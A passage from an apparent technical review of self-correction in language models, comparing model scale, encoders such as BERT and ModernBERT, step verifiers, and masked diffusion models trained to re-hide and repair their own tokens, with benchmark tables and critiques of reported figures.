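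Both problems probably affect the early results. A chain of thought has to be right at nearly every step to help, and graders count an unfinished one as wrong, which makes small models look worse than they are. But the choice of measurement doesn't explain everything, because Chen and colleagues counted changed answers directly and the share still fell from 7–16% in the 2B model to under 0.5% in the 4B model. With only one model at each size, we can't tell whether size caused the drop, or whether it would be gradual in a series with more sizes.

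### What a larger model might be needed for

The claim that models must be large to correct themselves can refer to broad competence, reliable error detection or skill on one narrow task, and the evidence differs for each.

Broad competence generally grows with size when the training is similar, and it helps with correction, as the larger Qwen2.5 models in section 2 suggest. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which models had to find and repair a fault in a copy of themselves. Of four models from one family, only the largest, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded. The 2B model never tried an edit, and the edits by the 4B and 9B models broke them. But this task requires a model to run tests, interpret the results and know a good deal about neural networks, so a model that fails it may still be able to correct an arithmetic mistake.

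Detecting errors reliably across many kinds of problem also seems hard for small models. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters often turned right solutions into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion or more used feedback better. The paper calls this a capability threshold, but it also cites studies in which models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters improved themselves, and suggests the result may depend on the task or model family.

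Small models can also struggle to fix errors that have been pointed out to them. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) told small models which of their answers were wrong and showed them the right ones. Each model then wrote itself a hint and used it to try the question again. Accuracy improved by only 4.4%, even though the models had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

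Even very small models can become skilled at one narrow task. The models that learned to undo false starts in section 4 had 124 million parameters, and the multiplication and Sudoku models needed only 4 million. Models with 1 million parameters struggled, so there is a minimum size, but it is thousands of times smaller than the sizes in the early claims. The skill these models gain is also narrow. The multiplication models were far less accurate on numbers a digit or two longer than those in their training, and checking their steps did not make up for the loss.

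## Encoder models compared with generative models

Models with only 4 million parameters learned to check their own steps and retry the bad ones (section 6). BERT-Base, a standard encoder, has about 110 million parameters but cannot revise a chain of thought, because it doesn't write one. Encoders can still learn to detect errors, so comparing them with generative models helps show which parts of reflection depend on generating text.

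### Why an encoder has nothing to revise

An encoder passes a text through a fixed number of layers, 12 in BERT-Base. Each layer updates the model's representation of every token, and the computation ends when the model gives its output after the last layer.

If an encoder is given the bakery problem with the product 7 × 16 hidden and predicts 102 instead of 112, it has no later step in which to detect the error. Its earlier layers may have favored other numbers, but it leaves no written reasoning to check.

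Like an encoder, a generative model has a fixed number of layers, but it runs through them again for every token it writes. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder and a generative model with 400 million parameters and 28 layers each. The encoder computes its answer in one pass through its 28 layers. Each token the generative model writes depends on the ones before it, so if it writes 100 tokens before its answer, the chain of computation behind the answer can be about 2,800 layers long.

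The model can also re-read what it writes. Once 102 is in its context, the model can check it or build on it, so the written steps make correction possible but do not make it likely.

*Change of Thought* (Mathur, Doan and colleagues, 2025) gives the theoretical version of this argument. All the models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that can solve only a limited class of problems, called TC⁰, in a single pass. These problems need no more layers of computation as the input gets longer. Running a transformer repeatedly on its own output removes the limit.

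This limit matters for problems that can grow without bound, so it doesn't stop an encoder from multiplying 7 by 16. It also applies to a generative model that has to answer in a single token, because the extra power of generative models comes from generating tokens in a loop rather than from reading left to right.

An encoder can generate text by running in a loop. To test their encoders on writing tasks, Weller and colleagues added three hidden positions to the end of a text, had the model fill in the first, and repeated the process. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored slightly higher than the generative model on ARC's science questions (35.6% against 33.6%), but the generative models did much better on average, especially at recalling facts and choosing how a passage continues. The procedure never changes earlier words, unlike some of the masked diffusion models in section 8.

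### What encoders learn about wrong words

Some encoders practice correcting errors during pretraining, but only in single words. The method in *BERT* (2018) selects 15% of the tokens in a text and trains the model to predict the original tokens. It hides 80% of the selected tokens, replaces 10% with random ones and leaves 10% unchanged. In the paper's example, "my dog is hairy" can become "my dog is apple", and the model has to restore "hairy".

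In a text of 1,000 tokens, BERT's training would hide 120, replace 15 and leave another 15 unchanged, and it would score the model only on those 150. Half of the 30 that remain visible are wrong, and nothing marks them out from the rest of the text. The model therefore has to detect and correct errors in one step, by judging whether each visible token fits and, if it doesn't, what should be there instead.

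Later encoders aren't always trained to correct wrong words. *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 250-million-parameter encoder whose training hides every token selected for prediction, instead of replacing some with wrong words.

*ELECTRA* (2020) goes further toward detection. One network, the generator, fills hidden positions with plausible words, which are harder to spot when wrong than random ones like "apple". A second network, the discriminator, then labels every token in the text as original or replaced. After pretraining, the developers keep only the discriminator, so the finished model can flag a suspicious word but has not been trained to suggest a better one.

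#### Why this is not the same as judging a step

ELECTRA's labels mark whether a word matches the original text, not whether it is correct. Suppose a web page contains the mistake "7 × 16 = 102" and the generator replaces 102 with 112. Training would teach the discriminator to label the correct number "replaced". Such cases are probably rare, but they show that the discriminator learns what people tend to write. This often helps it spot errors, because most people who write out a multiplication get it right.

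To judge a reasoning step, the model has to compare it with the question and the earlier steps. In the faulty bakery solution, the line "102 − 45 = 57" contains no arithmetic error and is wrong only because it uses the incorrect product from the line before. If a solution is based on a misreading of the question, every word and calculation in it may look normal.

Encoders are good at some comparisons of this kind. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Weller and colleagues' encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% after fine-tuning, while their generative model with 400 million scored 88.2%. MNLI uses ordinary English rather than mathematics, but finding a contradiction between two statements is a large part of finding a faulty step.

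### Encoders that score another model's reasoning

For several years, researchers have used encoders to check reasoning. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) trains a model to judge individual steps. To label steps as good or bad without paying people to do it, the researchers collect many solutions to each problem and compare those that reach the right answer with those that don't. If a step in a wrong solution appears in none of the right ones, they label that step and everything after it as wrong.

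In the bakery problem, correct solutions would contain 112 and then 67. A solution with 102 and then 57 would get two negative labels, because 102 appears in no correct solution. For reasoning in words, the researchers use RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI, to decide whether two steps mean the same thing. The method needs few resources, but it mislabels a sound but unusual step as wrong if no successful solution included it.

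*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, describes other encoders that read a step together with the question or the previous steps and judge whether it follows. Researchers trained one of these encoders on correct solutions that a language model had altered to contain errors. These errors, like those in injected-error tests, may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Today most process reward models, which score individual steps, are large language models with a small scoring component on top. It is hard to find a standard text encoder from the past two years that was trained on step labels. Recent encoders mostly score whole answers.

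*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined the scores of many verifiers, some with 70 billion parameters, in a system called Weaver. The paper then trained ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 396 million parameters, to predict Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the encoder kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance when it judged answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

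The paper says that using the encoder instead of Weaver saves 99.97% of the computation, but its own figures give a saving of about 97%. Scoring 100 answers takes 35.35 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations each) with Weaver and 1.01 with the encoder. The saving is still large, and it shows that a model can be useful for judging answers without being able to write them. However, the encoder learned from the scores of much larger models and would probably have done worse without them.

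*Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) also uses a small model to judge complete chains of thought. The model is trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and learns to give the right one a lower score, which the paper calls energy. It learns to choose between solutions, but the training doesn't identify which step in the wrong one failed.

*HSRM* (2026) comes closer to judging steps. Its verifier is a two-layer encoder that takes as input the generative model's internal activations at each step instead of the text, so it can use information that is missing from the text. But its training labels indicate only whether the final answer was right.

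Unlike a model writing a solution, a model checking one can see how it ends. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses this advantage by scoring the steps once in their normal order and once in reverse. When the model scores "7 × 16 = 102" in reverse order, it has already read the later steps. The reverse order worked better for early steps and the normal order for later ones, so the researchers combined the two scores. An encoder can use the steps both before and after each step in a single pass.

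These models score solutions but do not correct them on their own. A developer can use the scores to pick the best of 100 solutions, or can have the generative model try again when the score is low. Under the definitions in section 1, retrying in response to a low score is correction with outside feedback, not intrinsic self-correction. It could still work well in practice, because a separate checker may not share the generative model's tendency to overlook its own errors.

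### A logic test that favors encoders

If encoders are good at comparing statements, they might also be better at some kinds of reasoning. Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, tested this with SimpleLogic, a set of computer-generated puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. For example:

- Facts: Batman is kind. Batman is generous.
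- Rules: Kind and generous implies helpful. Helpful implies friendly.
- Question: Is Batman friendly?

Researchers fine-tuned several models on 40,000 logic puzzles that took up to seven steps to solve, then tested them on 3,600 new ones that took up to 11. A second test, also with 3,600 puzzles, replaced the adjectives with random characters, as in "Batman is a#d}". This leaves the logic unchanged, so a model should do worse only if it relies on familiar words rather than the rules of deduction.

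The researchers expected encoders to have an advantage because the rules can come in any order. When a generative model processes a rule, it can't yet use a fact that appears later in the text. An encoder can use both from the first layer.

BART and Flan-T5 in the table below are encoder-decoder models, which read the input with an encoder and generate the output with a decoder.

| Model | Fine-tuned on the puzzles | Ordinary words | Random characters |
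|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (encoder) | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| BART-Base (encoder-decoder) | Yes | 74% | 55% |
| Flan-T5 Base (encoder-decoder) | Yes | 76% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (generative) | Yes | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 (generative) | No | 64% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (generative) | No | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-5 (generative) | No | 100% | 100% |

BERT was slightly worse than Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary words but eight points better with random characters, although Qwen has about 15 times as many parameters. The test included so many puzzles that the choice of puzzles can't explain an eight-point gap. BERT also handled longer deductions better. With random characters, its accuracy fell to chance at seven steps, compared with three for Qwen.

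However, reading in both directions can't be the whole explanation. BART and Flan-T5 also read the puzzles in both directions, and they did almost as badly as Qwen with random characters.

BERT beat Qwen on accuracy with random characters, but on AUC, the paper's other measure, it beat Qwen only with ordinary words. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" puzzle than to a randomly chosen "no" puzzle, so guessing gives 0.50. With ordinary words, BERT had an AUC of 0.76 and Qwen 0.50. With random characters, both had 0.60.

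Qwen's results with ordinary words are also hard to reconcile. It got 73% of the puzzles right, but its AUC was no better than chance. Perhaps one answer was much more common than the other, or the scores used to calculate the AUC didn't match the answers the model gave. If one answer was much more common, the accuracies would also be less impressive. Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave a valid label for only 17.7% of the puzzles with random characters, and the researchers counted failed responses as "no". It still scored 61%, the same as the fine-tuned BERT.

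GPT-5, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, solved everything without fine-tuning. This fits the idea that writing out steps makes up for the limits of a single pass, though GPT-5 is also a far larger model with different training. It took about 90 hours to do the puzzles, while BERT took about ten minutes on different hardware. Roy and colleagues accept that generative models can match encoders at a large enough scale, but they recommend encoders for short deductions on a limited budget.

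The study is meant to test deduction and doesn't test revision. The facts and rules in each puzzle are correct by definition, and the model gives a single yes-or-no answer, so it never sees faulty reasoning, its own or anyone else's. BERT might solve a puzzle but miss a bad step in someone else's solution, just as the models in section 2 could solve most problems but rarely recovered from planted errors.

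With a small change, the puzzles would make a good test of error detection. They come with correct solutions, so researchers could alter one step, for example by concluding that Batman is friendly without establishing that Batman is helpful, and ask each model which step is wrong.

### The difference is not total compute

Although encoders are usually small, the formula from section 1 (6 × parameters × tokens) suggests that too little training isn't what keeps them from reflecting. NeoBERT trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens, which makes it one of the most heavily trained encoders. We can compare it with the earliest checkpoint of OLMo 2 from section 2, which continued "Wait," with the objection that 42.6 is not a whole number.

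| | NeoBERT | OLMo 2 7B, early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 250 million | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.1 trillion | 38 billion |
| Training compute | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Tokens the model had to predict | 420 billion | 38 billion |

NeoBERT used about twice as much compute, but it has no way to write such an objection. It also made about 11 times as many predictions, even though it predicts only a fifth of the tokens it reads. Compute alone therefore doesn't explain why only one of the models produces reflective text.

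The estimate for NeoBERT is probably too high. Le Breton and colleagues call 2.1 trillion tokens a theoretical total, because it includes the padding that fills short texts up to a fixed length. If half of those tokens were padding, NeoBERT and OLMo 2 would have used about the same compute. The argument would still hold, since NeoBERT would not have had less training than OLMo 2.

The comparison provides little evidence about what explains the difference. The OLMo 2 checkpoint has 28 times as many parameters as NeoBERT and was trained on different text. It also learned to continue text, while NeoBERT learned to fill gaps, which is enough to explain why only OLMo 2 writes objections. We can't conclude that NeoBERT understands errors less well, because nobody has given both models the same test of error detection.

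The phrase also does not show that the OLMo 2 checkpoint could correct itself. The researchers supplied the word "Wait,", and *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* lists the phrase as an example without saying whether the model then reached the right answer. People often point out that an answer should be a whole number, so the model could have learned the remark from its training text and produced it without checking any steps.

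Weller and colleagues trained encoders and generative models in pairs on the same text, which allows a cleaner comparison. Training either an encoder or a generative model with 400 million parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. The generative model can continue a solution, while the encoder is best at labeling it.

### An encoder that repeats its computation

If the problem is that an encoder makes only a single pass, it could repeat some of its computation without generating text. Mathur and colleagues built such an encoder, the SELF-Transformer.

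In a normal transformer layer, the model calculates a set of attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. It does this once per layer. The SELF-Transformer uses the weights to update its internal state, calculates new weights from the updated state, and continues until the state stops changing:

next state = attention weights from the current state × values from the input

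The process stops when a round changes the state by less than 0.01%, or after 100 rounds, so hard inputs can get more computation than easy ones. Every round uses the same parameters, so more rounds don't add parameters. In a small image classifier that the researchers built to study this process, the state settled for all but two of 60,000 images, usually in about five rounds.

The extra rounds helped on a simple task in which the model sees two adjacent tokens, then sees the first again and has to recall the second. With a single attention layer, the SELF-Transformer got 91.1% right, compared with 63.1% for a normal model.

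The results on standard language tests are less reliable. On GLUE, a collection of tests that includes MNLI, the paper reports an average of 88.4% for the SELF-Transformer in its table but 85.7% in its conclusion. On SQuAD, a reading test, it reports 95.2% in the table and 91.8% in the conclusion. All of these figures are well above BERT-Base's scores of 78.3% on GLUE and 88.6% on SQuAD. But the BERT-Base scores come from earlier publications, so the models may also differ in their training.

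#### Whether this counts as reflection

Repeating a calculation until it settles can produce a wrong answer, even though the process can look like reconsidering. For example, a rule that halves a number and adds 1 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on when it starts from 0, and 6, 4, 3 and so on when it starts from 10. Both sequences approach 2. If the right answer were 3, more rounds would not help, because the rule has no step that checks the current number against the problem.

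The SELF-Transformer goes back to the input in every round, so it can do more than this simple rule. Its early state might favor a wrong answer and its final state the right one, but Mathur and colleagues measured only final accuracy, which doesn't show whether that happened. Their results also don't show that the model examines its earlier states for mistakes, so for now it is better to describe it as an encoder with more computation per input.

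Researchers could test for something closer to reflection by reading out a provisional answer after every round, as Boppana and colleagues (section 5) did for each reasoning step, and then calculating the repair and damage rates between the first round and the last. A high repair rate would show that the extra rounds correct errors, even though the model never writes "wait". Researchers could also test whether a model with more layers and no repetition does equally well.

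### What a fair comparison would need

We found no experiment that trains encoders and generative models on the same data and then tests how well they revise. The closest work is by Weller and colleagues, who built paired models and tested them on classification, search and text generation.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained encoder-decoder and ordinary generative models on the same 1.6 trillion tokens, in sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. After pretraining alone, the generative models were much better at new tasks. After fine-tuning on instructions, the encoder-decoder models did about as well or better. A model that reads the question in both directions can evidently still write good answers, as long as it has a decoder. The tests included GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, but the models never had to recover from a faulty solution.

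Each existing comparison changes several things at once:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Weller and colleagues | Data, size, most of the training recipe | Reading direction, training objective, usual output |
| Zhang and colleagues | Data, written output | Architecture, training objective, number of tokens predicted |
| Roy and colleagues | Fine-tuning puzzles, yes-or-no output | Architecture, training objective, size, pretraining data |
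| NeoBERT and OLMo 2 | Compute, to within a factor of about two | Everything else |

Even in the best-matched pairs, reading direction and training objective change together, so we can't tell which one matters. The two models also learn different amounts from the same text, because an encoder learns only from the hidden tokens (30% of the text for most of Weller and colleagues' training), while a generative model learns from every token.

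Weller and colleagues began to separate these effects by continuing to train finished encoders as generative models. With 1 billion parameters, the converted encoder scored 18.9% on GSM8K, compared with 32.0% for the model that had been generative from the start. On MMLU, the converted encoder scored higher, with 37.0% against 27.0%. An encoder can therefore learn to write out solutions. A fairly short period of extra training did not make it as good at this as the generative model, but longer training might.

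These models would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Researchers could take partial solutions to simple problems, make a correct and a faulty copy of each, and fine-tune both models in a pair to label the faulty steps. Both would give the same kind of output, so their d′ scores (section 1) would show which detects errors better. The researchers could then hide the wrong number and ask each model to supply the right one. They would also need to run a version of the task in which the generative model could write out its working first, to measure how much the written steps add.

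Weller and colleagues released 236 checkpoints of each model, so the same test could show whether detection develops at the same rate in both. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) also released intermediate checkpoints for the *EuroBERT* encoders, which they tested on mathematics and code. If encoders detected faulty steps as early and as well as generative models but could rarely supply the right number, that would suggest that detection comes from learning to predict text of any kind and that correction requires training in generating text.

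## Bidirectional models trained to rewrite their own text

Encoders read in both directions but normally write nothing they could revise (section 7). Masked diffusion models also read in both directions, but they can write whole solutions. If they fail to revise, the evidence points to how developers usually train and run them rather than to bidirectional reading itself. Researchers have changed both the training and the way the models are run, without changing how they read, and the models then repaired some of their errors. So far, these have mostly been wrong words and symbols rather than errors in the argument.

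### How a masked diffusion model writes a line of arithmetic

In training, the developers hide a random share of the tokens in each text, from none to all of them, and the model learns to predict the hidden ones. To write an answer, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in a few at each step.

Suppose a model has almost finished the bakery problem from section 1 and treats each number as one token. Three numbers are still hidden:

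7 × 16 = ▢, and ▢ − 45 = ▢

The model predicts all three but keeps only the prediction it is most confident in. If that is 102 for the product, the next steps might go like this:

- 7 × 16 = 102, and ▢ − 45 = ▢
- 7 × 16 = 102, and 102 − 45 = ▢
- 7 × 16 = 102, and 102 − 45 = 57

To save time, models often fill several positions in one step, which causes a different kind of error. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 102 and 112 in each of the first two gaps. If it fills both at once, it chooses each number independently, so half the time the two numbers won't match.

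### Why a basic model keeps its mistakes

In the example, the model can't change 102 once it has filled it in. Wang, Schiff and colleagues trace this to the process the model learns to reverse (*Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, 2025). That process hides tokens but never swaps one for another, so every visible token in a training text is the original. Reversing it reveals hidden tokens and leaves visible ones unchanged.

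Changing the rule isn't enough, because training scores the model only on hidden positions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* that the model therefore gets no direct practice at telling correct visible tokens from incorrect ones. Even BERT's training includes some of this practice (section 7).

Some diffusion models are designed to avoid this restriction. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced an experimental open model from Google with 26 billion parameters. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, the model starts from 256 random tokens instead of hidden positions and can revise any of them. This ability does not guarantee that it will change the right tokens.

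### Correction without new training

The simplest remedy is to hide some of the visible tokens again and have the model refill them. Wang and colleagues' method, ReMDM, usually picks these tokens at random. It works on an existing model because a token that has been hidden again looks the same as any other hidden token.

Hiding tokens at random is wasteful. Suppose a text has 100 visible tokens, one of them wrong, and each step hides every token with a probability of 2%. After 50 steps, there is a 64% chance that the model has predicted the wrong token again at least once. By then it has also repredicted correct tokens about 99 times, counting repeats, and may have replaced some of them with wrong ones.

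With the same number of steps, ReMDM raised the score of a small model's free-form text from 0.04 to 0.40 on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing on a scale from 0 to 1. It improved reasoning much less. With LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the Countdown number game rose from 45.2% to 46.1%.

### Training a model to find and fix its errors

#### A score for how well each token fits

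Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, train the model to choose which tokens to hide. Their method, PRISM, gives every visible token a score:

score of a token = P(this token is the original | the rest of the text, with this position hidden)

If the text contains "7 × 16 = 102", the score for 102 is the probability that 102 belongs in the gap after "7 × 16 =", which should be close to zero.

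A basic model could estimate this probability by hiding each token in turn, but that takes a separate pass for every token. PRISM learns to score every token in one pass. In training, the researchers hide part of a real text, let the model fill a gap, and label the result 1 if it matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. If a given token in a given context matches the original two times out of 100, the score that minimizes the training loss is 0.02, which is the probability in the formula.

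The extra training is cheap. For a model with 170 million parameters, it took 164 million tokens, about 1,600 times fewer than pretraining. Kim and colleagues also used PRISM on a Sudoku model with about 29 million parameters, which soon solved more puzzles than it did with random re-hiding. For LLaDA 8B, they trained about 250 million additional parameters on 100,000 examples and tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems:

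| Steps used to write the program | No correction | Random re-hiding | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 25.6% | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| 512 | 34.1% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| 1,024 | 36.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% |

With 1,024 steps, PRISM was barely better than choosing at random, and on MBPP, another set of Python problems, it was slightly worse (32.3% against 32.9%). The learned score helps more when the model has fewer steps, presumably because each step wasted on tokens that are already right is then a larger share of the total.

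Kim and colleagues also looked at individual errors, which gives better evidence of correction than a change in the total. PRISM fixed 19 of 26 syntax errors in the HumanEval programs. The model made these errors itself, but a syntax error can usually be detected from the surrounding text, while an error in the program's logic may not be.

#### Learning what to hide from rewards

RemeDi, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Don't Settle Too Early*, also learns a confidence score, but applies it to every position, hidden or visible. At each step it keeps the positions with the highest scores and hides the rest, keeping more each time until the text is complete. In one example, the model wrote that something was "left for the pies", gave "left" a low score as more of the sentence appeared, and changed it to "used".

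Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers hide some tokens and replace others at random, and the model learns to give the replacements low confidence. Reinforcement learning with GRPO (section 3) then rewards correct final answers in mathematics and code. The reward affects both the choice of which tokens to hide and the choice of words. This is similar to the distinction in section 3 between deciding whether to keep an answer and producing one.

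RemeDi started from LLaDA 8B and reached 89.1% on GSM8K, 52.9% on MATH and 73.2% on HumanEval. The original LLaDA scored 83.4%, 43.1% and 45.7% when Schiff and colleagues tested it. These gains don't isolate the effect of correction, since RemeDi also had a great deal of extra training in answering such questions.

#### Practicing on the model's own output

*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin et al., 2026) trains a model to correct text it has written itself. In the paper's method, ProSeCo, the model fills all the gaps in a partly hidden text with its best guesses, then reads the completed text and learns to predict the original token at every position. When it writes an answer, the model alternates between filling gaps and correcting, and a correction can overwrite visible tokens directly.

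The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA 8B on about 400 billion tokens and compared it with versions that had other kinds of fine-tuning on the same data:

| Fine-tuning | Correction while writing | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 88.9% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 56.9% |
| Standard | Random re-hiding | 88.5% | 46.2% | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| With random errors | Yes | 89.0% | 48.5% | 64.0% | 56.9% |
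| ProSeCo | None | 91.4% | 52.0% | 69.5% | 57.4% |
| ProSeCo | Yes | 92.2% | 55.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

On three of the four tests, most of ProSeCo's advantage over standard fine-tuning remains when correction is switched off. On GSM8K, for example, training accounts for 2.5 of the 3.3 points and correction for 0.8. On the fourth test, MBPP, nearly all of the gain comes from correction. Kang and colleagues similarly found that training generative models on reflection mainly improved their first answers (section 5).

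ProSeCo needs two passes per training step, so Schiff and colleagues also gave the standard model twice as many training steps. It still did worse than ProSeCo on all four tests. They then ran ProSeCo's correction procedure on the standard model, but this didn't fix its errors. Extra computation while writing therefore explains the gains only if the model has learned to use it.

The table gives only net changes. Correction reduced the number of wrong answers by about 10% on GSM8K and 6% on MATH, but the model must have fixed a larger share of its wrong answers if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

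### Random errors and plausible ones

Training on random errors helped much less than training on the model's own output. *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) describes a likely reason. Random replacement might turn the bakery line into "7 × 16 = purple", which is easy to spot, while the model itself is far more likely to write "7 × 16 = 102". Training only on random errors gives a model few examples of plausible mistakes.

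Generative models have a similar problem when they learn from artificial errors (sections 2 and 4). Diffusion models can easily get around it, because a model can fill gaps in a real text and have its answers checked against the original. PRISM and ProSeCo both use this method. However, if the model fills a gap with a valid step that differs from the original, training still treats the step as a mistake.

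To measure how much the kind of error matters, Zhang and colleagues planted errors in working Python programs by replacing an operator, a name or a number, and kept only the programs that then failed their tests. The model masked every token to which it gave a probability of 90% or less, then predicted those tokens again. Running the program showed whether the repair worked.

Even without special training, some models repaired many programs with a single planted error when the procedure allowed them to correct visible text. Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, repaired 77.6%, although extra rounds of re-hiding lowered this to 73.2%. GPT-4.1 nano, a small generative model from OpenAI, repaired about 80%.

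The researchers then trained two versions of LLaDA 8B on the same code. One learned only to fill gaps, while the other also learned to restore visible tokens that the researchers had replaced at random.

| Version of LLaDA 8B | Planted error has the lowest confidence | Programs repaired after one round |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.5% | 55.1% |
| Trained to fill gaps | 15.2% | 60.0% |
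| Also trained to restore replaced tokens | 60.8% | 72.5% |

(The middle column covers only programs from HumanEval.) The difference in detection was already present after 200 training steps, or about 370,000 tokens. At that point, the version trained on replaced tokens gave the planted error the lowest confidence in 53% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the other version. This training was brief, but it built on what LLaDA had already learned about code.

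To make the errors more plausible, Zhang and colleagues drew them from a model's own five most likely predictions. Training on random errors still helped a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters, though the mismatch with these more plausible errors reduced the benefit. The model kept 72% of its advantage in repairs after four rounds, but only about half of its advantage in ranking an error as the most suspicious token.

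The models did far worse on their own incorrect programs, and no version repaired more than a negligible share. The typical failed program differed from the reference solution by 59 tokens, while programs with planted errors needed only one change. Zhang and colleagues consider repairing the models' own programs too hard a test to show whether a model recognizes its errors. But it is the closest of their tests to self-correction, and special training made no visible difference on it.

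### Re-hiding suspect tokens in LLaDA2.1

LLaDA2.1 is a later diffusion model that its developers trained to correct visible tokens. Its usual procedure replaces a token when a different one is the model's top choice and has a probability above 50%. This can miss an error. In Yao's example, a sentence about eating medicine, the model gave "eat" a probability of 41% and "take" 25%. The word "eat" stayed because it was still the top choice.

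Yao's method hides any token whose probability falls below 70%, even if it has found no better candidate. The model fills the gap in a later step, when it may have more context. To prevent endless changes, the method hides each position at most three times. The table gives results for the 16-billion-parameter version on GSM8K. The last column shows how many times the model runs per token written, which would be 1 for an ordinary generative model.

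| Correction method | Accuracy | Runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.28 |
| Usual replacement | 89.5% | 0.26 |
| Random re-hiding, small budget | 87.1% | 0.43 |
| Random re-hiding, large budget | 91.3% | 2.88 |
| Re-hiding tokens with low probability | 91.1% | 0.58 |

Random re-hiding can match Yao's method, but it needs about five times as much computation. Choosing the right tokens mainly reduces the computation needed for correction here, as it did with PRISM.

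Yao's method beat the usual replacement method on 15 of 17 benchmarks, with a median gain of about half a point. The largest gain was 3.7 points on a stricter version of HumanEval, or six more problems out of 164. On two sets of hard mathematics problems, the gains were 0.6 and 0.1 points. Yao's method used two to three times as much computation as replacement.

Yao's method needs no new training, but it seems to depend on earlier training in correction. It raised RemeDi's accuracy on GSM8K from 86.3% to 87.0%. Accuracy barely changed in two models without such training, going from 79.5% to 79.2% in Dream and staying at about 73% in LLaDA 8B. Dream could repair most single errors planted in a program, so its failure to improve here is another sign that planted errors are easier for a model to correct than its own.

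### ModernBERT as a chat model

A standard encoder can also become a masked diffusion model. *dLLM* (2026) describes how researchers turned ModernBERT into a chat model without changing its architecture. Encoders are normally trained with a fixed, fairly small share of the tokens hidden, so they never learn to write text from scratch. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT on questions and answers, hiding anywhere from none to all of each answer.

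The larger of the two ModernBERT models scored 9.3% on GSM8K and the smaller 3.6%. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an older generative model of similar size, scored 11.3%. On MATH, the larger ModernBERT scored 3.6% and Qwen 2.1%. All these scores are very low, and the dLLM project's original write-up calls the models "fun proofs-of-concept".

The experiment did not show that ModernBERT can revise its own text, because the training taught it to fill gaps rather than find wrong words among the visible ones, and the tests scored only its final answers. Adding PRISM would be a natural next step, since it worked on diffusion models with 170 million parameters or fewer. The model gets nine in ten grade-school math problems wrong, so a narrow task such as Sudoku would be a better first test of correction than mathematics.

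### From wrong tokens to wrong arguments

Most of these methods judge one token at a time, which works badly when an error has spread. Take the finished line from the start of this section:

7 × 16 = 102, and 102 − 45 = 57

If the model hides 57, the rest of the line supports 57. If it hides the second 102, both the product before it and the subtraction after it support 102. Only the first 102 conflicts with anything, and the later steps support even that one. Kim and colleagues accept that, for the same basic reason, PRISM's score can't fully capture errors in reasoning.

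The model might still correct the line in stages. If it changed the first 102 to 112, the second 102 would no longer match, and changing that would make the 57 look wrong. But every stage has to succeed, and before the correction is complete the model may change 112 back to 102 to agree with the rest. When a solution misreads the question, there may be no single token that looks wrong and that the model could change first.

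The results so far are consistent with this account. The clearest repairs are of syntax errors and single planted errors in programs, where running the code confirms that the repair worked. In mathematics, switching on correction in ProSeCo gives a net gain of about one to three points, and Yao's method gives slightly less than two on GSM8K. Some of those gains probably come from repaired calculations, but some could come from better-worded answers or lucky second attempts, and the totals don't separate these sources.

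A diffusion model's corrections also leave no trace in the finished text. If the model replaces 102 with 112 before it finishes, the reader sees only a correct solution, and counting reflection markers would miss the correction. This can still be intrinsic self-correction under the definitions in section 1, provided that the model detects the error itself. Random re-hiding is harder to count as reflection because it doesn't check the text for mistakes.

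Zhang and colleagues point out a more basic limit of filling gaps again, which is that the text has to stay the same length. The model can change 102 to 112, but if it left out the step of subtracting the 45 rolls sold, there is no gap for that step. A generative model can add the step by continuing to write. Diffusion models that write in blocks, such as RemeDi, could add it in a later block, but they would then be correcting themselves as a generative model does, by adding new text after the mistake.
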